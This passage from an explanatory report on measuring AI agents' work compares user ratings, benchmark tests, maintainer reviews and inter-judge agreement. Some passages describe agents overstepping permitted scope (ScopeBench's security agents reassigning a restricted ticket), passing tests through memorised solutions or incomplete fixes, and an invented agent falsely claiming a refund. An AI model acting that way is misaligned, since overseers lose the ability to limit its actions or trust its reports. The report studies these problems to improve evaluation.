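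That preference is also the study's most interesting result, because the benchmarks favoured GPT-5. Chen and colleagues sorted the sessions into seven types of task and matched each type to a public benchmark. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated Claude higher on four of the seven task types:

| Task type | GPT-5's user rating compared with Claude's | GPT-5's benchmark score compared with Claude's |
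|---|---|---|
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |
| Deep research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |

The two measures conflict on only three task types, fewer than "six of seven" against "four of seven" suggests. Both favoured Claude for administrative tasks and GPT-5 for the three types not in the table.

Chen and colleagues also report a negative correlation between the change in rating and the change in benchmark score across the seven types. The paper's text gives −0.11 and its table gives −0.18, and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 still has both. Recalculating the correlation from the table's seven rows gives about +0.30. With only seven points, none of these figures is informative, since the 95% interval around −0.18 runs from about −0.8 to +0.7. The correlation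 for the switch from Claude 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 was +0.66, but even the difference between that and −0.18 could easily be chance.

The individual rows are also imprecise, because some task types had as few as 35 ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 stars, which is plausible for this average, the mean of 35 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.4 stars, which is larger than the difference of around a third of a star between the two models.

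There is decent evidence that users were less satisfied with GPT-5 overall, but little evidence about which tasks made them less satisfied. The large gap for writing code from scratch is worth checking with more ratings.

### What the lower ratings picked up

Users may have noticed something real that the benchmarks missed, or they may have disliked GPT-5's manner while it did the work equally well. The session logs offer some clues. The proportions that Chen and colleagues report fit 231 Claude sessions and 133 GPT-5 sessions:

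| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per session | 19.2 | 13.5 | 0.028 |
| Sessions with a code push | 61% | 45% | 0.003 |
| Signs that the agent misunderstood | 28% | 18% | 0.039 |
| Signs of unfinished work | 46% | 35% | 0.036 |

Chen and colleagues interpret the first two rows as users giving up on GPT-5. They think people stopped prompting it sooner and didn't consider its changes worth pushing.

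The last two rows fit less well, since GPT-5 seems to have misunderstood users less often and left less work unfinished. But a language model detected these problems from the user's messages, and a user who leaves early has written fewer messages that could contain complaints. The figures would look the same if GPT-5 had needed less correction. With 13 features compared, a few p-values near 0.04 are also unsurprising, and only the drop in pushes is clearly more than chance.

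In the plan experiment, sessions with a visible plan averaged 13.2 user messages, against 19.2 without one. That is about the same drop as with GPT-5, although it could be chance (p = 0.07). But users rated the plan sessions slightly higher, and Chen and colleagues describe them as having better engagement. If fewer messages can accompany either a better or a worse rating, the drop alone doesn't show that users gave up on GPT-5.

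The pushes are better evidence, because a user who pushes code has decided to keep it, at least for now. Pushes fell along with the ratings, which gives the ratings some support. But across individual sessions, the correlation between the two was only 0.117, so a rating only weakly predicts whether the user pushed the code, and a push doesn't show that the code works.

None of the 15 features records whether the code passed tests or how long the agent took. The rated sessions have no verified outcomes, so a false-accept rate can't be calculated like the ones for customer service, where approval had almost no relation to success. Benchmark scores can't replace those outcomes because the scores come from other people's tasks. When user ratings and benchmark scores differ here, either could be the better guide to whether the developers got working code.

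### The 95% who didn't answer

The users who gave a rating chose to do so. If that choice depends on how satisfied they were, the average is wrong however many ratings come in. This is **non-response bias**, and an invented example with 1,000 sessions shows how large it can be:

| | Sessions | Rating they would give | Share who answer | Ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 5 stars | 6% | 36 |
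| Dissatisfied users | 400 | 2 stars | 3% | 12 |

If everyone answered, the mean would be 3.8, but the 48 ratings that arrive have a mean of (36 × 5 + 12 × 2) / 48 = 4.25. The 4.8% response rate is close to PULSE's and doesn't look suspicious. Collecting more ratings in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the mean. With 1,747 ratings, the 95% interval would run from 4.19 to 4.31.

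Prediction-powered inference uses the sessions of people who didn't answer, but its correction assumes that the model's average error is the same for rated and unrated sessions. That assumption fails in the example. The model learns from ratings that average 4.25, so its predictions for rated sessions are right on average. Most of its predictions for unrated sessions are too high, because true satisfaction there averages about 3.8. Detecting this error would require ratings from the people who didn't answer.

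The method can correct only the part of the difference that can be predicted from the session's features. A perfect model would remove the bias, but it would also make asking for ratings unnecessary. If a user's decision to answer depends only on their satisfaction, a model with a correlation of 0.29 corrects about 8% of the difference (0.29²). The estimate would move from 4.25 to about 4.21, still far from 3.8.

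Song and colleagues ran a similar test on their housing data. They made expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a known price, then tried five prediction-powered methods and an ordinary analysis of the known prices. All six gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew with the multiplier. The smallest multiplier, two, is the same as the ratio of response rates in the example.

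Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on the 15 features. The only moderate difference was that users who gave ratings had sent more messages. In a random pair of one rated and one unrated session, the rated one would have more messages about two-thirds of the time. The other differences were small or negligible. Rated and unrated sessions therefore seem similar in kind of task and use of git, but the comparison can't show how satisfied the users who gave no rating were. For this reason, Song and colleagues consider the assumption largely untestable from data and want researchers to justify it by how they designed the study.

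Even the direction of the bias is unknown. If feedback skews toward severe problems, as Anthropic's guide warns, the mean rating is too low. Swapping the two response rates would give the same 1,000 sessions a mean of 3.29.

PULSE is mainly for comparing versions, and some of the bias cancels out if both groups of users answer in the same way, but they may not. Suppose a second version satisfies the same 60% of users, but its dissatisfied users tend to close the window, so only 1.5% of them answer. Its observed mean would be 4.57 instead of 4.25. That false difference of 0.32 stars is about the size of the real result for GPT-5.

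In the GPT-5 comparison, the two models' users may well have answered at different rates, because rated sessions tend to be long and GPT-5's sessions were shorter. The true gap is larger than the reported one if frustrated GPT-5 users left without rating, and smaller if satisfied ones got what they wanted quickly and left. The researchers could learn a lot by asking a random sample of users for a rating and following up with those who don't reply, perhaps offering a payment.

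### Looking at the code instead

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ratings "may not fully capture agent work quality", and suggest that future studies also measure whether the agent resolved the issue. Ratings may miss problems partly because the stars appear as soon as the agent stops. The developer may not have run the code by then, and a bug can go unnoticed for days.

Three of the same researchers moved away from ratings in their next study, *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues call user ratings "subjective and noisy" and instead track what happens to the agent's code. Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, a proposal that someone can accept ("merge") into the project. The study records whether the pull request was merged and what the researchers call code survival, the fraction of the agent's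 lines still present in the final merged version. If the agent wrote 200 lines and 150 remain, survival is 0.75.

These records support the original complaint about benchmarks independently of the star ratings. Wang and colleagues trained a "critic", a model that predicts from a record of the agent's work whether the agent succeeded. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5) on real work, scoring 0.48 for predicting merges and 0.45 for predicting code survival. The best critics trained on real sessions reached 0.64 to 0.69.

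They conclude that passing a benchmark's tests differs from producing code people keep. That may be right, but the critic could also have been poor. When choosing the best of eight attempts at a *benchmark* problem, it succeeded 46% of the time, while random choice would have succeeded 58% of the time.

Tracking the code also leaves most of the work unmeasured, since only about 4% of the 152,000 segments have a survival score, no better than the response rate for star ratings. The missing segments aren't a random sample, because work that never reached a commit (a saved change in git) can't get a score, and some of that work is presumably bad. A merge is still a human verdict, because it records someone's decision to accept the code, and that person is often a reviewer who has read the changes.

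## Maintainers who reject code that passes the tests

Maintainers are the programmers who look after an open-source project and decide which changes to accept. They read a change before accepting it, so their approval should be better evidence than a star rating from a user who may not have run the code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared maintainers' verdicts with an automated check of the same work in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers rejected most of the agent-written changes that had passed the check, as well as about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted.

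### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The check comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from problems that were reported and later fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the written report (the "issue") and the code from before the fix. When it finishes, a program runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the problem is gone. Tests in the second set passed both before and after, so they show whether the agent broke something that used to work. A patch has to pass every test in both sets.

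Programmers wrote those tests for one particular fix, so the tests can reject other valid fixes. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue reports that the software ignores a setting called "copy". The test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words that the project's developers settled on later, in a discussion the agent can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for such problems, with three people judging each task. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which eliminated 68% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

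### What the maintainers decided

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, which runs tests. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The four reviewed 296 patches by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged, but METR did not tell them which patches were human. They worked on GitHub, as in a real review, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and explained why.

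The main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject any agent patch that failed the tests. These are the averages for the five models:

| | Share of agent patches |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 57.6% |
| Passed the tests and accepted by a maintainer | 22.7% |
| The same, divided by the 68% acceptance rate for human patches | 33.4% |

The share of patches that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Adjusting for noise reduces the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The percentages in the table are derived from these two published gaps. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR says that roughly half of such patches would not be merged even after the adjustment, which is slightly higher than the adjusted rejection rate of 42%.

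The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large pytest gap could come from a strict reviewer or from tests that miss more problems.

### Why they said no

Maintainers sorted their rejections by cause. Some patches didn't fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

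If a patch passes the tests but doesn't fix the problem, the agent failed the task and the tests missed it. It is harder to classify a patch that works but is poorly written. Lu, Pan and colleagues give an example in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), which describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The task was to send every warning in a program through one new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. Under the maintainer's criteria, that is enough to block the merge.

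The agent did its task if the task was to produce the right output, but not if it was to contribute code that the project can maintain. Part of the 24-point gap therefore comes from maintainers asking for more than the tests measure.

The mix of these causes varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many of the failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which may be related to its lower star ratings from OpenHands users.

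Tests can check some of what maintainers ask for. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements from real code reviews, such as staying compatible with older versions, into separate executable tests. Many of the agents' repairs passed the functional tests but failed the review-based ones.

### Human patches that failed a second review

The 47 human patches served as a control. Each had already passed a real review and the tests, so perfectly consistent reviewers would have accepted nearly all of them. The maintainers accepted 32 (68%).

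Most of the rejected human patches were probably close to mergeable. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was, and the human patches averaged about 90%, with around 85% of them scoring at least 80%. If any patch scoring more than 80% counts as accepted, the raw gap between the test results and the maintainers' verdicts on agent patches shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8.

METR attributes the low acceptance rate partly to subjective judgment about the final details. One maintainer may insist on a change that another wouldn't request. Measuring this disagreement requires two people to review the same patch. The study had two scikit-learn maintainers but divided the patches between them, so it has no paired verdicts from which to calculate their agreement (kappa).

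Standards may also have changed since the projects merged these patches, and a maintainer who rejects an old patch under a newer rule isn't being inconsistent. But it is unclear whether any change made standards stricter or looser. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, and the same happened in projects without agents. More permissive reviewers would accept more of the old patches, so this recent trend can't explain the rejections.

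The maintainers also had to review the patches without the automatic checks that projects normally run on each proposed change, which show whether it passes the tests and follows the style rules. These checks weren't available for the old versions of the code, and the maintainers knew only that the patches had passed a set of tests. A careful maintainer might request changes to a patch that they would have accepted after seeing the usual checks pass.

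The same reviewers judged the agents' patches and the human patches under the same conditions, so comparing the two groups removes some of these effects. The comparison removes them fully only if they affect both groups equally. The blinding was also imperfect. METR concedes that a maintainer might recognise a human patch already in the project, or guess from the style that an AI wrote the code.

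Guessing that a patch was written by an AI could affect a maintainer's decision. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers' reasons for closing AI-written contributions ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". The 239 practitioners surveyed in Roy (2026), *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, did not treat AI authorship as a reason for rejection in itself, but people may not act the way they say they do in a survey. Asking the four maintainers to guess the source of each patch would have shown how well the blinding worked.

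The control is also small. The 95% confidence interval for 32 out of 47 is 54% to 80% (Wilson's method), and the published standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the adjusted gap would be between about 15 and 29 points, so some gap remains, but its size is much less certain than the standard error implies.

### Correcting for the reviewers

Suppose maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches. Some of those they reject are good, and some of those they accept may be bad. Let *q* be the share of the agent's patches that are really good, *a* the share of good patches that reviewers accept, and *b* the share of bad patches that they accept. Then:

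observed acceptance = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Solving for *q* gives:

*q* = (observed acceptance − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The human patches give an estimate of 0.68 for *a*. If reviewers never accept a bad patch, *b* is 0 and *q* is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%, which is the adjustment METR makes. If reviewers accept 10% of bad patches, *q* is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%.

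Allowing for mistaken approvals therefore lowers the estimated share of the agent's patches that were good. In the study, an acceptance rate of 39% for test-passing patches implies that 58% of them were good if *b* is 0, but 51% if *b* is 0.10. The published adjustment sets *b* to 0, so it corrects for reviewers being too harsh but not for their being too lenient.

The study's only hint about *b* comes from 31 agent patches, covering 27 issues, that maintainers reviewed even though the patches had failed the tests. For one issue, METR concluded that the tests had rejected a valid patch, but a maintainer could equally have approved a bad one. If so, maintainers accepted bad patches at a rate of about 4%, with an interval from 1% to 18%. The rate could be higher for bad patches that pass the tests, since these are presumably harder to spot.

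Maintainers sometimes accept bad work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make software faster. The researchers measured the results and found that 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 gave no significant gain or made performance worse. Reading code is a poor way to find out how fast it runs, and the tests submitted with the fixes helped little because in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the unfixed code.

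Those 9 failures give a false-accept rate of 30%, but that is a share of the accepted patches, while *b* is a share of the bad patches. Converting one into the other requires the number of bad patches that maintainers rejected. A better way to estimate *b* would be to slip patches with known bugs into the review queue.

The correction also assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for human and agent code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The odds that a merged contribution needed a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans in the same projects over the same period. Either reviewers miss more faults in agent code, or agent code has more faults to begin with.

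A maintainer can catch a broken fix that passes the tests, but one maintainer's rejection is weak evidence about a patch. These reviewers would have rejected 32 of every 100 patches as good as the human ones. That rejection rate is tolerable when comparing agents over hundreds of patches, if the study includes a control.

### Tests that reject correct code

If the tests reject some correct patches, the agents are better than their test scores suggest. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to fix this problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

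OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a worse result. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand implementation details that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% |
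| Tests check for extra features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for a strong model, which are more likely to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 tasks. If the other 362 tasks have no faults, that is 16% of the full benchmark, still well above Epoch AI's estimate.

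Faulty tests could explain part of the gap between tests and maintainers, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject, including any good patches that the tests failed by mistake. Adjusting for METR's own estimate of the tests' error rate, one issue in 27, barely changes the result, but that estimate is imprecise and the patches weren't a random sample. If maintainers would have accepted 18% of the failing patches, the top of the estimate's interval, the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 13.

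OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited it too. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI first used an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

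The best models were passing 80% of SWE-Bench Pro by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. This is partly because tests can also be too weak. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often chose incomplete test coverage, which lets unfinished work pass, as the main fault. The agents did so in 4.1%.

Memorization may also help explain why agents pass tests with code that maintainers reject. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of tasks or their human solutions, sometimes word for word. An agent that has seen the solution can supply a function name that isn't in the issue.

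*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, another collection of coding tasks, and repaired some of them. On 154 repaired tasks, the same model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts than before the repair. Its results didn't change on 92 unrepaired tasks. The audit also found 484 wrong patches that passed the tests, and stricter tests caught 264 of them.

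### Newer models

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. The human patches in the control were finished versions. For this reason, METR doesn't claim to show a limit on what agents can do, and suggests that better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. However, maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

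The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which is several generations behind those in use now. There is only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers was widening. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model that wasn't the best available when it came out, cuts the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the gap was narrowing.

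The blog Entropic Thoughts concluded from the same data that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year, because a constant acceptance rate predicted the results slightly better than a rising one. Five models are far too few to establish that. In The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, instead expects even a tenfold shortfall to disappear quickly if AI capabilities keep doubling every three to six months.

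Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, and METR's *Notes* had no new version as of mid-November. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, for which maintainers of 36 projects wrote criteria for accepting or rejecting patches, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores 0, and other patches get a weighted score. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the October version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

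These scores aren't comparable to the 33.4% from SWE-bench Verified, because the tasks are much harder and a weighted score isn't an acceptance rate. Maintainers also don't read the patches. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading relies on hidden tests and the maintainers' written criteria, some of which a language model applies. Fixed criteria should make the verdicts more consistent than those of four people working alone. But the published results don't include a control like the 47 human patches, so it is unclear how many merged contributions would pass.

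Merge decisions in real projects provide more recent evidence, although the reviewers aren't blinded and the tasks aren't matched. Davis (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 agent-written contributions with 1,130 human ones, all meant to improve performance and collected up to June 2026. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' contributions and 73.3% of the humans'. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal emulator library SwiftTerm, estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that about 80% of the contributions he receives now involve AI. He says AI fixes have gone from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right over the past year.

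## How often trained judges of agent work disagree

METR couldn't measure how often its maintainers disagreed, because only one of them reviewed each patch. In several other studies, two or more trained people independently judged the same agent run. How well they agreed depended heavily on the question they were asked.

### Did the agent finish the task?

Judges agree best on whether the agent did its task. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues collected 931 runs by four agents that operate Android phones. Nine graduate students labelled the runs as successes or failures, with two to four students labelling each run. They could replay a video of the run, step through the screenshots, and read the agent's actions and reasoning.

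Three other studies gave judges similar evidence or checked the same kind of verdict. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six researchers who study web agents labelled 1,302 runs, but a second person labelled only about 100 of them, all by GPT-4o on one benchmark. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three experts each labelled the same 100 runs by agents that read images and then use simulated phone apps.

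*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work across several desktop applications. Ten graduate students marked each item on a task's checklist as passed or failed, and a run was complete only if it passed every item. A second student labelled 30% of the runs by three of the agents.

| Study | Raw agreement between two judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, phones | 88.4% | about 0.77 |
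| Lù and colleagues, web | 89.3% | about 0.78 |
| Ma and colleagues, images and apps | about 89% | 0.78 |
| Hu and colleagues, EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 |
| Hu and colleagues, OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 |

("About" marks an estimate based on the share of runs that succeeded.)

In four of the six rows, two judges disagreed on about one run in nine. The other two rows show much less disagreement, mainly because those agents rarely completed a task. OpenCUA-72B completes about 5% of these tasks, so two judges would agree on about 90% of its runs by chance alone.

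*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.77, but it doesn't belong in the table because it compares people with an LLM judge. Four annotators divided 128 iPhone runs between them, so no two people judged the same run. The results still hint at where verdicts diverge. People and the LLM judge never differed on the 27 criteria about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but they differed on 15% of the 166 criteria about whether it had reported the right answer. The LLM judge's weakness may explain some of that, but judging a summary also leaves more room for interpretation than checking whether the agent tapped something.

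### Did it stay within its permitted scope?

An agent can finish a task by doing something it was told not to do. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in agents that look for security holes in websites. In one task, the agent logs in as an ordinary helpdesk analyst and must find out whether that account can read a restricted ticket. It is allowed to try opening the ticket, but not to reassign the ticket to itself, which would unlock it.

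Five annotators reviewed 100 runs and marked every command they considered out of scope. Marking even one command amounted to judging the run a violation. All five agreed on 68 runs, 57 as violations and 11 as in scope.

That 68% can't be compared directly with the 88.4% for phone agents, because five people are much less likely to be unanimous than two are to agree. When five people split four to one, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, and when they split three to two, 4 of the 10 do, so the average pair must have agreed on 81% to 87% of the runs. If their mistakes were independent, five judges as consistent as the phone annotators would be unanimous on only about 73% of runs.

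Kappa, which is a better basis for comparison, was 0.64 here, so agreement was lower than on whether an agent had finished, but not drastically. One reason is that a single command can change the verdict on a whole run. The annotators were unanimous on 88.1% of individual commands, but a long run contains many commands on which they can disagree.

The annotators also agreed more often on violations than on runs that stayed in scope. They were unanimous on 77% of the 74 runs that a majority called violations, compared with 42% of the 26 that a majority called in scope. One obvious breach is enough for them all to call a run a violation, but to agree that it was in scope, every annotator has to find nothing wrong anywhere in the log.

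### When should someone have stepped in?

Hu and colleagues also asked their annotators to find the step where each failed run went wrong, but they reported agreement only on whether the run was complete. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) measured agreement about timing directly, but on a very small scale.

Three annotators read one 56-action run in which an agent based on Claude struggled with a bug in the astronomy library astropy before fixing it. For each action, they decided whether someone should have told the agent to pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify what was confusing it. All three had the same written rubric, under which intervention should be the exception. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, with none flagged by all three.

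| Annotators | Actions both flagged | Expected by chance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.9 | 86% | 0.35 |
| A and C | 3 | 2.1 | 70% | 0.09 |
| B and C | 0 | 1.6 | 63% | −0.18 |

The raw percentages are respectable only because everyone left most actions unflagged. Krippendorff's alpha for all three annotators was 0.05, barely above chance.

Requiring annotators to flag exactly the same action is a harsh standard. According to Modgil, the annotators saw trouble in the same late stretch of the run but called for different kinds of intervention. Agreement would probably be higher if flags a few actions apart counted as a match.

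The briefing also affected the labels. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, so Modgil discarded those labels, explained the task again and asked for new ones. With only one run and three annotators, the study can't show how much annotators usually disagree about timing, but it does show that a shared rubric isn't enough to make them agree. It's also unclear what the right answer would be for an agent that eventually succeeded without help.

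### Comparing professional work

A legal memo or a slide deck has no test suite, so researchers ask professionals to judge it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, used 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Three experts graded each piece of AI work, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

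The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. If we treat each comparison as a choice between two options that win about equally often, raters who guessed would agree 50% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.42. That kappa is far below the figures for judging whether an agent finished its task.

Some of this disagreement comes from different priorities rather than error, because the experts considered style, structure and appearance as well as correctness. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so two competent accountants could pick different winners if one cares more about how a spreadsheet looks. The experts may also have recognised some of the models, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

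*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated agents' work on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture and game development. For each project, three evaluators compared the agent's work with a human freelancer's and voted yes or no on whether a reasonable client would accept it, with the majority deciding. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

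The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept the work, but they accepted the best agent's work on only 2.5% of projects. At that rate, chance alone would produce 95% agreement, so the figure can't be compared directly with GDPval's 71%. Individual evaluators probably accepted somewhat more projects than the majority did, so they may have agreed more often than chance would predict. But if 94.4% is an average over pairs, kappa can't have been higher than about 0.44.

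The evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables on a three-way scale, and agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance (a kappa of about 0.35). They disagreed outright, which counts as "hard" disagreement, in only 5.9% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex. The 94.4% agreement rate mostly reflects how poor the agents' work was, so it doesn't predict how often evaluators will agree about borderline work.

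### When experts disagree with the automatic check

Lù and colleagues compared their experts' labels with the official automatic checks of five web benchmarks. If the experts were right, the checks recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. Of the runs that the checks passed, 16.2% had failed according to the experts, a smaller share than for any LLM judge in the study. The checks' main fault was missing real successes, as these success rates on the benchmark WebArena show:

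| Agent | According to experts | According to the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The checks penalised some agents more than others. They ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher, so anyone using the checks to choose between the two would have picked the worse agent.

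One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the check failed the answer because it accepted only the park's name by itself.

The experts disagree with each other too rarely to explain the gap. If they make mistakes independently, their 89.3% agreement implies that each mislabels about 6% of runs. If GPT-4o's true success rate were 25.6%, a 6% error rate would raise the experts' figure to only about 28%, far below 42.3%. The experts could all have made the same mistake, such as believing an agent's false claim, but they had the screenshots and could inspect the website.

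These people therefore judged better than the checks did, unlike the customer-service panel, which saw only the messages. However, an exact text match is a poor check for a question with many correct phrasings. The result is a reason to have people audit checks, but it doesn't show that people would judge better than a well-written check.

### What a larger panel can fix

Suppose each judge's rating of a run equals the run's true quality plus a random error with variance *s*², and the judges' errors are independent. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of *k* ratings has variance *ks*². Dividing the sum by *k* to get the mean divides the variance by *k*², so the mean has variance *s*²/*k*.

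An error that all the judges share doesn't shrink. In this invented example, judges use a seven-point scale and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, so *s*² is 0.81. In the last column, every judge also believes the agent's false claim that it issued a refund, which adds one point to every rating. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Judges (*k*) | Variance of the mean (*s*²/*k*) | Typical error, independent errors only | Typical error with the shared point added |
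|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.04 |

Using nine judges instead of one cuts the typical error by two-thirds in the third column, but by less than a quarter in the last column. The error in the last column never falls below 1, however many judges we add.

Judges often share some of their errors. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean of *k* judges' ratings is *s*² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*), where *s*² is the variance of a single judge's error. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of nine judges' ratings is only as precise as the mean of 1.8 independent ones.

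Adding judges makes majority votes more reliable in the same way. GDPval's 71% agreement is what we would expect if each expert picked the wrong winner about 18% of the time. A majority of three such experts would be wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority of nine about 1%. These estimates hold only if there is a right winner and the experts make mistakes independently. If they disagree because they value different things, adding experts only gives a more precise estimate of how opinion is split.

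Expert grading also takes a lot of time. GDPval already requires 1,980 comparisons per model, at more than an hour each, because three experts judge each of three attempts at every task.

METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had already merged, so more reviewers per patch would have helped. The customer-service panel's members agreed well but still missed failures. They needed to see the shop's database, and adding more raters would have helped little.

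### What is lost in settling a disagreement

Most of these studies end up with one label per run. Wang et al. and Lù et al. had annotators discuss disputed runs until they settled on a label. Hu et al. brought in a third annotator, and the other studies with panels of three or five mostly used a majority vote.

Discussion can make a label more accurate. If only one of three annotators notices that a booking never went through, they would lose a vote two to one. In a discussion, they can show the others the screenshot. But the most confident annotator may talk the others out of a correct verdict. After a discussion, the annotators' errors are no longer independent, so the formula for averaging doesn't apply to their revised verdicts.

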